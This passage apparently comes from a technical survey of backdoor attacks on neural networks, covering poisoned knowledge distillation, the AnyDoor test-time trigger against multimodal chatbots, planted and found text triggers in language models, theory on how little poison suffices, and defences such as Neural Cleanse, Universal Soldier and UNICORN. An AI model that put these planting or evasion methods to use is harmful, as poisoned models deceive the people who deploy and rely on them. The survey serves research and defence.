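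As the earlier table shows, the trigger rarely worked before poisoning but usually worked on the students afterwards. It passed the weak-trigger test in nearly every case. With another teacher design, RegNet, two benign students exceeded the 10-point margin, at 10.6 and 11.2 points.

The learning rate made the greatest difference. At the original rate of 0.01, the backdoor worked on 100% of triggered pictures in the CIFAR-10 teacher but on 3.6% in its student. The student's figure rose to 33.5% at a rate of 0.001 and 97.4% at 0.0001. Lowering the rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 also reduced the teacher's accuracy from 91.2% to 87.2%.

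Wang and Zhao think fast fine-tuning creates a narrow response that affects only triggered pictures, so it doesn't show in the teacher's answers on clean pictures. Slow fine-tuning, in their view, spreads the association through features that the teacher also uses for clean pictures. This slightly biases the teacher's probabilities on those pictures, and the student copies the bias. Consistent with this, raising the weight on the teacher's probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the attack's success rate on the student from 18.5% to 99.5%, and raising the temperature from 1 to 3 increased it from 21.1% to 96.0%.

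The trigger does not have to come from an adversarial search. A white 5×5-pixel square raised a benign teacher's target predictions by only 0.6 points. After the same fine-tuning, it worked 98.5% of the time on the teacher and between 75% and 91% on the students, depending on the distillation method. The patch that failed in SCAR can therefore survive distillation if the attacker plants it differently.

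### Does the attacker care where the success comes from?

An attacker could reply that only the outcome matters, and that poisoning can make an unreliable perturbation reliable. In the example at the start, poisoning raises the stronger trigger's success rate by only 15 points, but it cuts failures from one in five to one in twenty. If the attack has to work on four signs in a row and each attempt is independent, the chance of success rises from 41% to 81%.

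Some of Wang and Zhao's results support this. On ImageNet-50, they doubled the perturbation budget and then loosened the limits on how often the trigger could fool a benign model. The trigger's success on the benign teacher rose from 7.1% to 21.9%, so it was no longer weak. Its success on the poisoned teacher's student rose from 42.8% to 88.8%, and the poisoned teacher became slightly more accurate. Wang and Zhao suggest that a stronger trigger moves images closer to the target class, so the network has less to change. Phan and colleagues gave a similar explanation for compressed networks. An attacker may therefore do best with a trigger that has some adversarial effect, even though that effect makes the backdoor's own contribution harder to measure.

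The origin of the effect matters more to a defender, because a repair that only restores a benign model cannot stop a trigger that already works on benign models. Wang and Zhao tried to clean their poisoned teacher with Neural Attention Distillation, a defence that fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean pictures and uses it to correct the original. The attack's success rate fell from 99.97% to 5.8% on the teacher and from 97.5% to 3.3% on its student, although the teacher's accuracy also fell, from 88.0% to 70.7%. Wang and Zhao concede that ADBA and SCAR may resist such repair better, but argue that this would be because those attacks' triggers also fool clean networks.

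They also argue that an attacker with full access to the teacher may prefer a genuine backdoor for physical attacks, because a simple patch can trigger it, like the yellow square Gu and colleagues used. However, they did not test physical triggers in distillation.

### Test-time backdoors

The benign-model control requires a poisoned model to compare with a benign one. *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes AnyDoor, an attack that involves no poisoning. The victim is a chatbot that answers questions about pictures. The attacker adds a universal perturbation to every picture the chatbot sees, for instance by sticking a patterned film on a robot's camera. The chatbot answers ordinary questions roughly as before, but if a question contains the word "SUDO", it responds with a sentence the attacker chose.

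With $M$ for the chatbot, $q$ for a question, $T(q)$ for the same question with the trigger word and $s$ for the attacker's sentence, the perturbation minimises

$$\sum_k L\big(M(x_k+v,\,T(q_k)),\,s\big)+L\big(M(x_k+v,\,q_k),\,M(x_k,q_k)\big).$$

These two terms have the same roles as the two sums in the ordinary backdoor problem. One produces the attacker's answer when the trigger is present, and the other preserves normal behaviour when it is absent. But here the unknown is $v$, and the model's parameters stay fixed.

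Lu and colleagues computed perturbations with 500 steps of PGD. One version changed only a border six pixels wide. Computed from 40 pictures and questions, it made the chatbot LLaVA-1.5 produce the exact target sentence for 89.5% of new questions about natural photographs when the trigger word was present. Without the trigger word, the answers resembled the original ones, scoring 73 out of 100 on a measure of overlapping word sequences. The success rate averaged 65.1% over ten random pairs of trigger words and target sentences.

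Whether AnyDoor's trigger counts as weak depends on what one calls the trigger. The word "SUDO" alone would pass Wang and Zhao's test because it should have almost no effect on an unpoisoned model, but the word and the perturbation together would fail because they work on such a model. Lu and colleagues use the term "backdoor" because the attacker prepares the attack at one time and sets it off at another, whereas with an ordinary adversarial example both happen at once. If a backdoor has to be planted during training, AnyDoor is a universal adversarial attack that needs an extra condition to activate.

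The attack also differs from a planted backdoor in practice. The attacker can switch to a new trigger word by computing another perturbation, without retraining the chatbot. The defender can end the attack by removing the film from the camera. Repairing the model's parameters would be pointless because nobody has altered them.

### The same kind of trigger, planted or found

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, obtained universal text triggers both by planting them and by searching for them. The victim takes a language model trained to fill in missing words and adapts it to a task such as detecting fake news. The classifier adds a phrase with a blank, such as "It was ...", to each text, and the word the model predicts for the blank determines the label. The attacker does not know which task the victim will choose.

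To plant triggers, the attacker continues training the language model so that each of six rare strings, such as "cf" and "mn", forces a fixed internal output at the blank. To find triggers, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and looks for short phrases that make it less likely to fill in the correct word. With $h_\theta$ for the model's output at the blank, $w$ for a trigger, $u_w$ for the fixed output assigned to it, and $p_\theta(y\mid x,w)$ for the probability of the correct word $y$, the two problems are

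$$\textbf{Planting:}\;\;\min_{\theta}\sum_{w,x}\lVert h_\theta(x,w)-u_w\rVert_2\qquad\textbf{Searching:}\;\;\min_{w}\sum_{x}\log p_\theta(y\mid x,w).$$

The planting attacker also keeps the ordinary training loss so that the model still works on clean text. On six tasks, the planted triggers succeeded 99.5% of the time on average, the best set of found triggers 49.9%, and random words about 18%. An attack counts as successful if any trigger in its set turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The attacker can try six planted triggers but only three found ones, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too large for the extra tries to be the main reason for it.

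The planted triggers were also harder to remove than the found ones. They kept working when the victim adapted the model with more examples, while the found triggers became less effective. A filter that deletes out-of-place words cut the planted triggers' success rate on hate-speech detection from 99.6% to 87.9%, and the found triggers' rate from 51.1% to 17.9%.

The triggers found work on a model that nobody has poisoned, so they count as adversarial under the benign-model test. But they included phrases such as "Videos Loading Replay", which Xu and colleagues conclude came from scraps of web-page code left in the training text. If so, the model learned a false association from its data and acts on it when the phrase appears, as a poisoned model does, except that nobody planted the association on purpose. A benign model is therefore an imperfect reference point, because it may have learned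 accidental triggers from its training data.

Xu and colleagues inferred this origin from the wording of the triggers and did not test it by retraining a model on cleaned text. Another of their results suggests that this origin is not the full explanation. The same triggers succeeded about 41% of the time on classifiers built from BERT, which was trained on books and Wikipedia articles. Those sources should contain far less web-page code. The researchers did not run a random-word comparison for BERT, so some of that success may come simply from inserting irrelevant words.

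Later attacks used text triggers that would be harder for such a filter to remove. *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (2023) uses the prompt itself, a phrase added to the text, as the trigger, so the attacker inserts no strange words. The poisoned examples also keep their correct labels.

In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the teacher is clean and the attacker poisons the pictures used for distillation. The poisoned pictures carry a trigger and an adversarial change that makes the teacher give them the target label. The student learns the backdoor by copying those answers, even when only 10% of the pictures are poisoned. The adversarial change causes the teacher's wrong labels, but the student's response to the trigger can still be a genuine backdoor. The relevant control would test the trigger, without the adversarial change, on a student distilled from clean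 pictures.

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing backdoors in large language models mostly do not pass to students either. It therefore builds the trigger from words that often appear separately in popular distillation datasets. The clean data does not contain the complete trigger, so the teacher behaves normally, but the individual words give the student enough signal to learn the backdoor. As with BackWeak's white patch, the trigger survives distillation because of how it relates to the clean data, not because it can fool a benign model.

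## Why small perturbations both fool models and are easy to learn

An adversarial perturbation is useful as a backdoor trigger because it already shifts a benign model's predictions and because a network in training usually learns it from few poisoned samples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer evidence that both effects have the same cause. They trained networks on images whose labels matched only the adversarial perturbations, and these networks classified clean images well above chance.

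### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

The experiment on CIFAR-10 went as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the clean training set.
2. Choose a target class $t$ for each training picture, either at random or by taking the next class in the list.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD to make the classifier answer $t$, keeping the Euclidean length of the change within 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.
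4. Replace the picture's label with $t$.
5. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on clean pictures with their true labels.

A change of that length, spread evenly, moves each pixel value by about 2 levels out of 255. Nearly every picture in the new training set looks mislabeled to a person. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones.

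| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The next-class version is the harder test because every cat in the training set is labeled "deer", so a network that learned from the visible animal would call clean cats deer and score close to zero. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned something from the noise that also holds for clean pictures.

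Ilyas and colleagues call that something a non-robust feature. A feature here is any function $h(x)$ that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful but non-robust if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,h(x)\big]>0\qquad\text{but}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\,y\,h(x+\delta)\Big]<0.$$

Some features agree with the label on clean pictures, but an attacker can reverse that agreement within the perturbation budget. Suppose a faint texture has an average strength of 1 brightness level in cat pictures and −1 in dog pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A classifier that used only this texture would be right 97.7% of the time. An attacker who lowers the texture's strength by 2 levels in a typical cat picture gives it the strength of a typical dog picture, so the classifier labels it a dog. The shift fools the classifier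 because the texture distinguishes cats from dogs, and another network can learn from the shift for the same reason.

A second experiment supports the idea that the vulnerability comes from the data. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that mostly contained the features used by an adversarially trained network. A network trained normally on this set was 85.4% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 21.9% accurate under attack with a perturbation budget of 0.5. A network trained normally on the original images scored 0.0% under the same attack.

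Non-robust features would also explain why perturbations computed on a surrogate work on other networks, which probably learn similar features from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class pictures, and the designs that learned most from them were also the most vulnerable to adversarial examples made on the original network. The researchers suggest that universal perturbations are non-robust features too.

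If the network uses a targeted universal perturbation as ordinary evidence for the target label, a picture that carries both the perturbation and that label looks mislabelled only to people. Backdoor training then increases the weight the network gives to evidence it would use anyway, which fits AdvDoor's success at hiding poisoned samples among genuine ones.

### How much of the signal is in the noise?

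Robust features, which small changes cannot reverse, explain part of the random-label result. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that PGD also leaves faint traces of the target class's robust features. Goh trained a linear model on the random-label set using only ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on clean pictures, so these traces account for part of the 63.3%. The same test on the next-class set gave only 6.8%, which is below chance, so the 43.7% remains good evidence for non-robust features.

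Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial perturbations carry no such signal. Nakkiran attacked one network while keeping ten others, trained on the same task, confident in the true class:

$$\min_{\delta}\;L\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

The resulting perturbations almost always fooled the attacked network but hardly ever fooled a newly trained one. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of perturbation. The figures below are for a Euclidean budget of 2.5, five times the one Ilyas and colleagues used.

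| Perturbation | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | After training on relabelled pictures: clean pictures given their true class | After training on relabelled pictures: clean pictures given the next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's version | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With Nakkiran's perturbations, the network ignored the noise and learned the wrong labels from the visible content. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that the perturbations the network failed to learn from were also the ones that did not transfer. This strengthens the link between transferability and learnability. For a backdoor attacker, success against a surrogate alone is therefore a poor sign that a trigger is learnable, and success against several separately trained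 networks is a better one.

Nakkiran also turned the next-class experiment into a poisoning attack on correctly labelled pictures. In that experiment, a bird perturbed towards "cat" has the label "cat". Moving every label back one class gives the same picture its correct label, "bird", and the network learns that cat-like noise means "bird". Based on the figures of Ilyas and colleagues, such a network would give clean pictures the previous class's label 43.7% of the time, calling cats birds and dogs deer. The attack is not a backdoor because it has no trigger, and the attacker would have to perturb the entire training set. But it shows that faint noise can outweigh the visible content of correctly labelled pictures, which is what Turner and colleagues wanted from the noise in their clean-label attack.

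### A trigger as one more feature of the data

If an adversarial perturbation can be a real feature of the data, a defender may struggle to say how a planted trigger differs from a natural feature. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that there is no difference without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the trained model towards "cat". The poisoned pictures were plausible because some cats wear hats, and a dataset with many such photographs could teach a model the same association by accident.

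In their other example, which needs no poisoning, adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary model classify the picture as a tennis ball, which is one of ImageNet's classes. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* argues more broadly that most known kinds of injected backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

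Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence relies on an assumption, stated or not. The methods of Tran and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues assume that poisoned and clean pictures separate inside the network, and an attacker who knows this can design a trigger that violates it. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be a model's average margin (its confidence in the given label) on pictures with some feature, when $k$ other training pictures have that feature too. The feature's strength is

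$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k),$$

the gain from one more such picture. They argue that a successful trigger must be strong at some point, because $g$ has to rise from a low value without poison to a high value with it.

To estimate the strength of features, they trained 100,000 models for each attack they studied, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. They then removed the pictures that seemed to support the strongest feature and retrained. Across eight versions of BadNets-style attacks and the attack of Turner and colleagues, accuracy on triggered pictures ranged from 11% to 76% before the removal and from 83% to 85% after it. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by up to about 3 percentage points.

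In one version, with 5% of the data poisoned, the trigger at first appeared to have almost no strength, because even half of the dataset contained enough poison to teach the model the trigger fully and one more poisoned image made no difference. Training on random subsets of 30% solved the problem. A universal perturbation used as a trigger raises a different problem, because $g(0)$ may already be high. Khaddaj and colleagues exclude this case by treating a model that responds to the trigger without poison as already compromised. Their guarantee therefore covers triggers that are weak in Wang and Zhao's sense, but may not cover AdvDoor's.

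*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a malicious trainer who can plant a backdoor even if the honest training method produces models without adversarial examples. Activating the backdoor requires a secret key, whereas anyone may search for natural adversarial examples. The backdoor also needs a far smaller change to the input. For inputs with $d$ values, the change grows as $d^{\epsilon}$ for some small $\epsilon$, compared with about $\sqrt d$ for natural adversarial examples. This trainer controls the training process, but an attacker who can only contribute pictures has to choose a trigger that the victim's network will learn by itself.

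### A model with exact answers

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, study a problem simple enough to separate a trigger's adversarial effect from the effect of poisoning. Pictures from two classes form two Gaussian clouds, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of the first class, adds a trigger $\alpha v$ and relabels the result as the second class. Here $v$ is a direction of length 1 and $\alpha$ is the trigger's strength. The outcome depends on

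$$S=\sqrt{\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu},\qquad T=\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v},\qquad \rho=\frac{\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}{S\,T}.$$

$S$ measures how far each class centre lies from the midpoint between the classes, in standard deviations of the noise. $T$, here a number rather than the trigger function, converts the trigger's strength $\alpha$ into the same units, so the trigger's full size is $\alpha T$. The alignment $\rho$ is −1 if the trigger points straight from the source class to the target class and 0 if it is unrelated to the difference between them.

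Without poison, training produces a linear classifier that is right with probability $\Phi(S)$, where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. A typical source picture lies $S$ standard deviations on the correct side of the boundary, and the trigger changes that distance by $\alpha T\rho$. The attack success rate on this benign model is therefore

$$\Phi(-S-\alpha T\rho).$$

Take $S=2$, which gives 97.7% accuracy on clean pictures, and a trigger of size $\alpha T=3$:

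| Alignment $\rho$ | Calculation | Success without any poison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\Phi(-2)$ | 2.3% |
| −0.5 | $\Phi(-0.5)$ | 30.9% |
| −1 | $\Phi(1)$ | 84.1% |

The 2.3% in the first row is the classifier's ordinary error rate, so only the first trigger depends entirely on poisoning. If poisoning raised all three success rates to 95%, it would add about 93, 64 and 11 percentage points, respectively. The last two triggers are also universal perturbations, because adding them changes a linear classifier's score by the same amount for every picture.

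Seddik and Seddik say that a trigger with negative $\rho$ "is not a backdoor", because it always succeeds without poisoning if it is strong enough. That seems too strict for a trigger like the one in the middle row, where poisoning would still account for most of a 95% success rate.

The formula also shows that testing a trigger on a benign model can miss how much its adversarial effect helps poisoning. Suppose $S=3$ and the trigger moves pictures one standard deviation towards the target class. Its success rate on a benign model rises only from 0.1% to 2.3%, so it looks harmless, but poisoning now has to cover two standard deviations instead of three. This may be why Liao and colleagues' adaptive mask did so much better than their patterned mask, even though the adaptive mask rarely fooled models without a backdoor.

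### Faint patterns in quiet directions

Dividing by the noise makes $T$ largest in directions where pictures vary least. A change in such a direction can be many standard deviations long and still be too faint for people to notice. If the classes also differ in that direction, the change fools a benign model. In the cat and dog texture example, $S=2$, $\alpha T=4$ and $\rho=-1$, so a shift of 2 levels succeeds 97.7% of the time. When the classes don't differ in that direction, the change has no effect on a benign model, but a network can easily learn the change as a trigger from poisoned samples.

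The *Checkerboard* trigger is of this second kind. Its design maximises $(\alpha T)^2$, in the notation used here, without taking the classes into account. Adversarial search and the checkerboard calculation may therefore produce learnable triggers for the same reason, with the difference being in $\rho$.

Seddik and Seddik's formula implies that $T$ is large where the data vary little, although they remark that it is large where the data already vary a lot. The formula agrees with earlier theory, summarised by Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, that backdoors in normally distributed data are most successful along the direction of least variance.

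Peinemann and colleagues also prove that, in an extreme case, a single poisoned sample is enough to plant a backdoor. The sample contains a very strong pattern in a direction along which clean data hardly vary. If clean data do not vary along that direction at all, the poisoned linear model behaves exactly like the clean one on clean inputs, so the backdoor does not change its accuracy on them. The proof requires a stronger sample as the training set grows, and they do not consider whether a defender would notice it.

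### What less poison costs the attacker

An attacker who can poison fewer samples needs a stronger trigger. Seddik and Seddik calculate how much stronger for a single artificial neuron,

$$f(x)=w^{\top}x+\frac{\beta}{2}\,(u^{\top}x)^2+c.$$

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second measures how far the picture lies along a direction $u$, forwards or backwards, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Some theories of neural networks treat features like $u$ as fixed at random before training. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random $u$ is almost perpendicular to the trigger, so the second term can't detect the trigger and only the linear term matters. A network that learns its features can turn $u$ towards the trigger.

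A negative score means the second class, which is the label on the poisoned samples. With fixed features, poisoning therefore tilts $w$ away from the trigger, by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. The trigger moves a picture a distance $\alpha$ in its own direction, so the resulting fall in the picture's score grows as $\pi\alpha^2$. With learned features, poisoning gives $\beta$ a value proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. The squared term multiplies this by another $\alpha^2$, and the effect grows as $\pi\alpha^4$. For a trigger with $\rho=0$ and a small poison fraction, the strength needed for a given success rate is

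$$\alpha_{\text{fixed}}=\frac1T\Big(\frac{2k}{\pi}\Big)^{1/2},\qquad \alpha_{\text{learned}}=\frac1T\Big(\frac{4k}{\pi}\Big)^{1/4},$$

where $k$ depends only on $S$ and the desired success rate. With 100 times less poison, the first model needs a trigger 10 times stronger and the second a trigger about 3.2 times stronger. For $S=2$ and a success rate of 90%, $k$ is about 2.7, which gives these trigger sizes:

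| Poisoned share of the source class | Fixed features, size $\alpha T$ | Learned features, size $\alpha T$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 232 | 18 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,321 | 57 |

A defender who assumed fixed features would greatly overestimate how visible the trigger must be. Checking clean accuracy would not help much either, because in both models poisoning leaves it unchanged to first order in $\pi$.

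Seddik and Seddik present the result as a theoretical counterpart to a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues, who needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in language models regardless of the training corpus's size. The match is only partial, because if the corpus grows 100-fold and the number of poisoned documents stays the same, the poisoned share falls 100-fold and, under the formula, the trigger must be 3.2 times stronger.

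### Tests on image data

Seddik and Seddik tested their predictions with pairs of classes from three image collections. For each pair, they measured each class's average image and the variation around it (the covariance), then drew artificial samples from matching Gaussian distributions. The required trigger strength closely followed the predicted powers of $\pi$. This confirms the algebra for realistic averages and covariances, but it is weak evidence about real images, which are not Gaussian. The tests also poisoned between 1% and 36% of the source class, far above the fractions at which the two predictions differ most.

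They also list success rates for individual trigger strengths. In each cell below, the model with learned features comes first and the linear model second, with 1% of the source class poisoned:

| Data | Clean accuracy | Success, $\alpha=1$ | Success, $\alpha=3$ | Success, $\alpha=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial clouds | 93% / 93% | 8% / 8% | 30% / 14% | 70% / 33% |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 97% / 85% | 97% / 15% | 99% / 28% | 100% / 59% |
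| Pullovers and coats | 97% / 94% | 95% / 7% | 99% / 10% | 99% / 25% |
| CIFAR-10 ships and birds | 71% / 66% | 53% / 33% | 97% / 28% | 99% / 42% |

Learned features helped the attacker in every case except with the faintest trigger on the artificial clouds. But the theory predicts equal clean accuracy for the two models, and their accuracy differed by 12 points on handwritten digits, so part of the attacker's advantage there may come from some other difference between the models. In a further test, the attacker could use a weaker trigger at every poison fraction against a neural network that learned its features than against the same network with frozen features.

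The theory also covers only one neuron and two classes, and it assumes that the attacker always relabels the poisoned samples. The theory's formulas assume that $u$ points exactly along the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik let training determine the direction, its overlap with the trigger was 95% of the maximum for a trigger of size 4 and 64% for one of size 16. The formulas also apply only to $\rho=0$, so they don't cover a trigger that is partly adversarial.

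### Poisoning near the decision boundary

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, offer a different account of why few poisoned samples can be enough. They look at the space of a network's features, where pictures of each class form a dense cluster and few pictures lie between the clusters. Let $z$ be a picture's features, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ the centres of two classes. The ambiguous band between the classes contains the points for which

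$$\Big|\Big(z-\frac{m_1+m_2}{2}\Big)\cdot(m_1-m_2)\Big|\le\varepsilon.$$

Because clean images rarely fall in this band, a few poisoned ones can determine which class the model assigns to it, with little effect on clean accuracy. Feng and colleagues state that, if training changes the parameters only slightly, the share of the band not classified as the target class shrinks exponentially with the number of poisoned samples.

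Their attack, *Eminence*, looks for a universal pattern that sends pictures of every class to the same small region. With $R(x)$ for a surrogate's features and $T_p(x)$ for picture $x$ blended with pattern $p$, the attacker minimises the average distance between triggered pictures:

$$\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\big\lVert R(T_p(x))-R(T_p(x'))\big\rVert_2.$$

This search does not use a target class. Feng and colleagues argue that a pattern that must work for all classes at once will end up in a region between them, and that the labels of the poisoned samples then assign that region to the target class.

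On CIFAR-10, the attack poisoned 0.01% of the training data, or five pictures. With a ResNet-18, it succeeded 99.4% of the time with relabelled pictures and 99.8% with correctly labelled ones, while accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. Narcissus succeeded 39.1% of the time at the same poisoning rate. On Tiny-ImageNet, the attack's success rate was above 99%, but the ResNet-18 lost more than 5 points of accuracy, which fits badly with the claim that poisoning the band barely affects accuracy.

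Both this account and that of Seddik and Seddik explain how a little poison can have a large effect. In the solvable model with $\rho=0$, the trigger adds a new signal and leaves pictures as far from the boundary as before. *Eminence* achieves much of its effect before poisoning, by moving pictures to a region where a benign model is unsure. In the two-class model, a trigger that moves a typical source picture exactly to the boundary has $\alpha T\rho=-S$ and succeeds $\Phi(0)$, or 50%, of the time without any poison.

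With ten classes, the trigger's success rate on a benign model could be lower or higher. If the trigger gathers all pictures in one small region, a benign model should assign most of them to the same class, which might happen to be the target class. Feng and colleagues' main results do not include this rate, so they do not show how much the five poisoned pictures contributed.

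## Using adversarial search to find and remove backdoors

A defender who receives a trained network and suspects a backdoor usually has neither the trigger nor the poisoned images, but can use adversarial search to look for small changes to an image that make the network assign it to a particular class. If poisoning has made one class unusually easy to reach, the search should reveal it. The defender can then train the network to resist the changes found by the search.

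### Trigger inversion

Neural Cleanse, the 2019 trigger-inversion defence that many of the attacks above evaded, runs its search once for every class the network knows. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, point out that the method assumes a trigger of one kind, a fixed pattern $p$ that covers part of the picture. A mask $m$ sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. For each class $t$, the defender solves

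$$\min_{m,p}\;\sum_i L\big(f_\theta((1-m)x_i+mp),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1,$$

where the sum runs over clean pictures and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the size penalty. The size $\lVert m\rVert_1$ adds up the mask's values, so a solid patch of 3×3 pixels has size 9. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start from a random mask and pattern, and adjust them by gradient until most pictures with the pattern get the label $t$.
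2. Shrink the mask as far as possible while the pattern still works, and record its size.
3. Repeat this for every class, and flag a class if its mask is much smaller than the others.

Zhao and colleagues used nearly the same search, but with a known mask and no size penalty, to design the video patch that served as their trigger. They ran it on a benign model, whereas the defender runs it on a suspect model to recover an existing trigger.

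Inversion relies on the shortcut that a backdoor opens from every class to the target class. In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues compared their own method with Neural Cleanse. The patterns Neural Cleanse found had an average size of 51.6 on clean CIFAR-10 networks and 8.9 on networks with a 3×3-pixel trigger, close to the trigger's nine pixels. With a 2×2-pixel trigger, the average was 8.7, about twice the trigger's four pixels, so the search evidently finds a pattern that works, which may differ from the one the attacker planted.

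The search can also settle on a feature unrelated to the backdoor, such as airplane wings, which lead a network to the class "airplane" without any poisoning. In an example from Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, the pattern also hardly changed from its random starting point because the search mostly adjusted the mask. Such a search will probably miss a complicated trigger.

### Starting from a universal perturbation

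*Universal Soldier* starts the search from a targeted universal perturbation instead of random noise. The defender needs only a few hundred clean pictures, 300 in most of the tests. Using much the same loop as Liao and colleagues, but on pictures from all classes, the defender computes a perturbation $v$ that aims to move at least 60% of them to class $t$. The defender then splits $v$ into a mask and a pattern, so that $v=mp$, and refines both by minimising

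$$L\big(f_\theta(x'),t\big)-\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x')+\lVert m\rVert_1,\qquad x'=(1-m)x+mp.$$

SSIM is the structural similarity index, so the second term rewards patterns that only slightly change how the picture looks. The table shows how many backdoored models each method flagged. Latent Backdoor is an attack meant to survive when the victim retrains the network for a new task.

| Data and trigger | Backdoored models | Neural Cleanse | *Universal Soldier* |
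|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small patches | 100 | 93 | 98 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, patches | 45 | 44 | 44 |
| CIFAR-10, Latent Backdoor | 15 | 11 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10, input-aware triggers | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Traffic signs, small patches | 30 | 30 | 25 |

Across the first four rows, *Universal Soldier* found 171 of 175 backdoors, although its own summary gives 157 of 160. Neural Cleanse found 148 of the same 175, and more than half of its misses were input-aware backdoors. Its masks for those backdoors averaged 0.0 in size, apparently because the size penalty shrank them to nothing before the search found a working pattern. Neither method flagged any of 65 clean CIFAR-10 networks, but each flagged 3 of 15 clean traffic-sign networks. The ImageNet tests included no clean networks, so they don't measure false alarms.

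The method assumes that universal perturbations are smaller on backdoored models. In one network with a backdoor in class 0, the pattern for that class had a size of 4.49, while those for the other classes averaged 53.76. But these sizes were measured after the refinement, which penalises size, so they do not show that the original universal perturbations differed. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues also suggest saving time by reusing a perturbation computed on a similar network. A reused perturbation cannot contain the suspect network's own backdoor, so the refinement would have to find it. In that case, the universal perturbation may help mainly as a better starting point than noise.

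The search can still mistake a class's natural features for a trigger. In a test on handwritten digits, the researchers removed the size penalty and recovered a pattern for each class. The search tended to find features of the digit itself for clean classes and features of the trigger for the backdoored class. The method therefore works only if the trigger is smaller than the natural features. The researchers suspect that traffic signs have features strong enough to produce patterns as small as a trigger. The defender also had only 300 pictures, about seven for each of the 43 kinds of sign, and the researchers expect that more data would help. But more data would not remove natural shortcuts, such as the tennis ball that Khaddaj and colleagues described, which can make an ordinary network look backdoored.

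Comparing classes also works only if most of them are clean. *Universal Soldier* assumes a single target class. An attack such as *IU*, which plants a trigger for each of 1,000 classes, could make all the patterns small, so none would stand out.

### Inverting triggers that are not patches

No single patch reproduces a warp like WaNet's or a photographic filter. Wang and colleagues therefore look for a fixed pattern in some other representation of the picture. If a function $\phi$ converts a picture into that representation and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back, the trigger is

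$$T(x)=\phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\,\phi(x)+mp\big).$$

When $\phi$ leaves the picture unchanged, this is Neural Cleanse's formula. The defender doesn't know which representation the attacker used, so *UNICORN* trains one neural network to act as $\phi$ and another as its inverse, while also searching for $m$ and $p$. Applying both networks in turn must nearly reproduce the original picture, the mask must stay small, and the triggered picture must look similar to the clean one.

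With so much freedom, the search could easily find a transformation that has nothing to do with the backdoor. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues add a condition based on their finding that when a backdoored network recognises a trigger, a small part of its activations almost entirely determines the answer. The search selects about 10% of the activations in a late layer, takes their values from a triggered picture, and takes the rest from a different, clean picture. The network must still classify this mixture as the target class.

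Wang and colleagues tested *UNICORN* on nine network designs and eight attacks, including patches, blended images, filters and WaNet. The inverted triggers succeeded 95.6% of the time on average. This figure measures how often the triggers work, not how accurately the method tells backdoored networks from clean ones. A strong universal perturbation on a benign network might also override the rest of the image and satisfy the extra condition, so running the same search on benign networks is an important control.

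### Other patterns that set off the same backdoor

If inversion can find a working pattern that differs from the planted one, disabling one pattern may leave others working. Abad and colleagues argue this in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. In their view, poisoning creates a region in the network's feature space that leads to the target class, and many different patterns, which they call alternative triggers, can move a picture into it.

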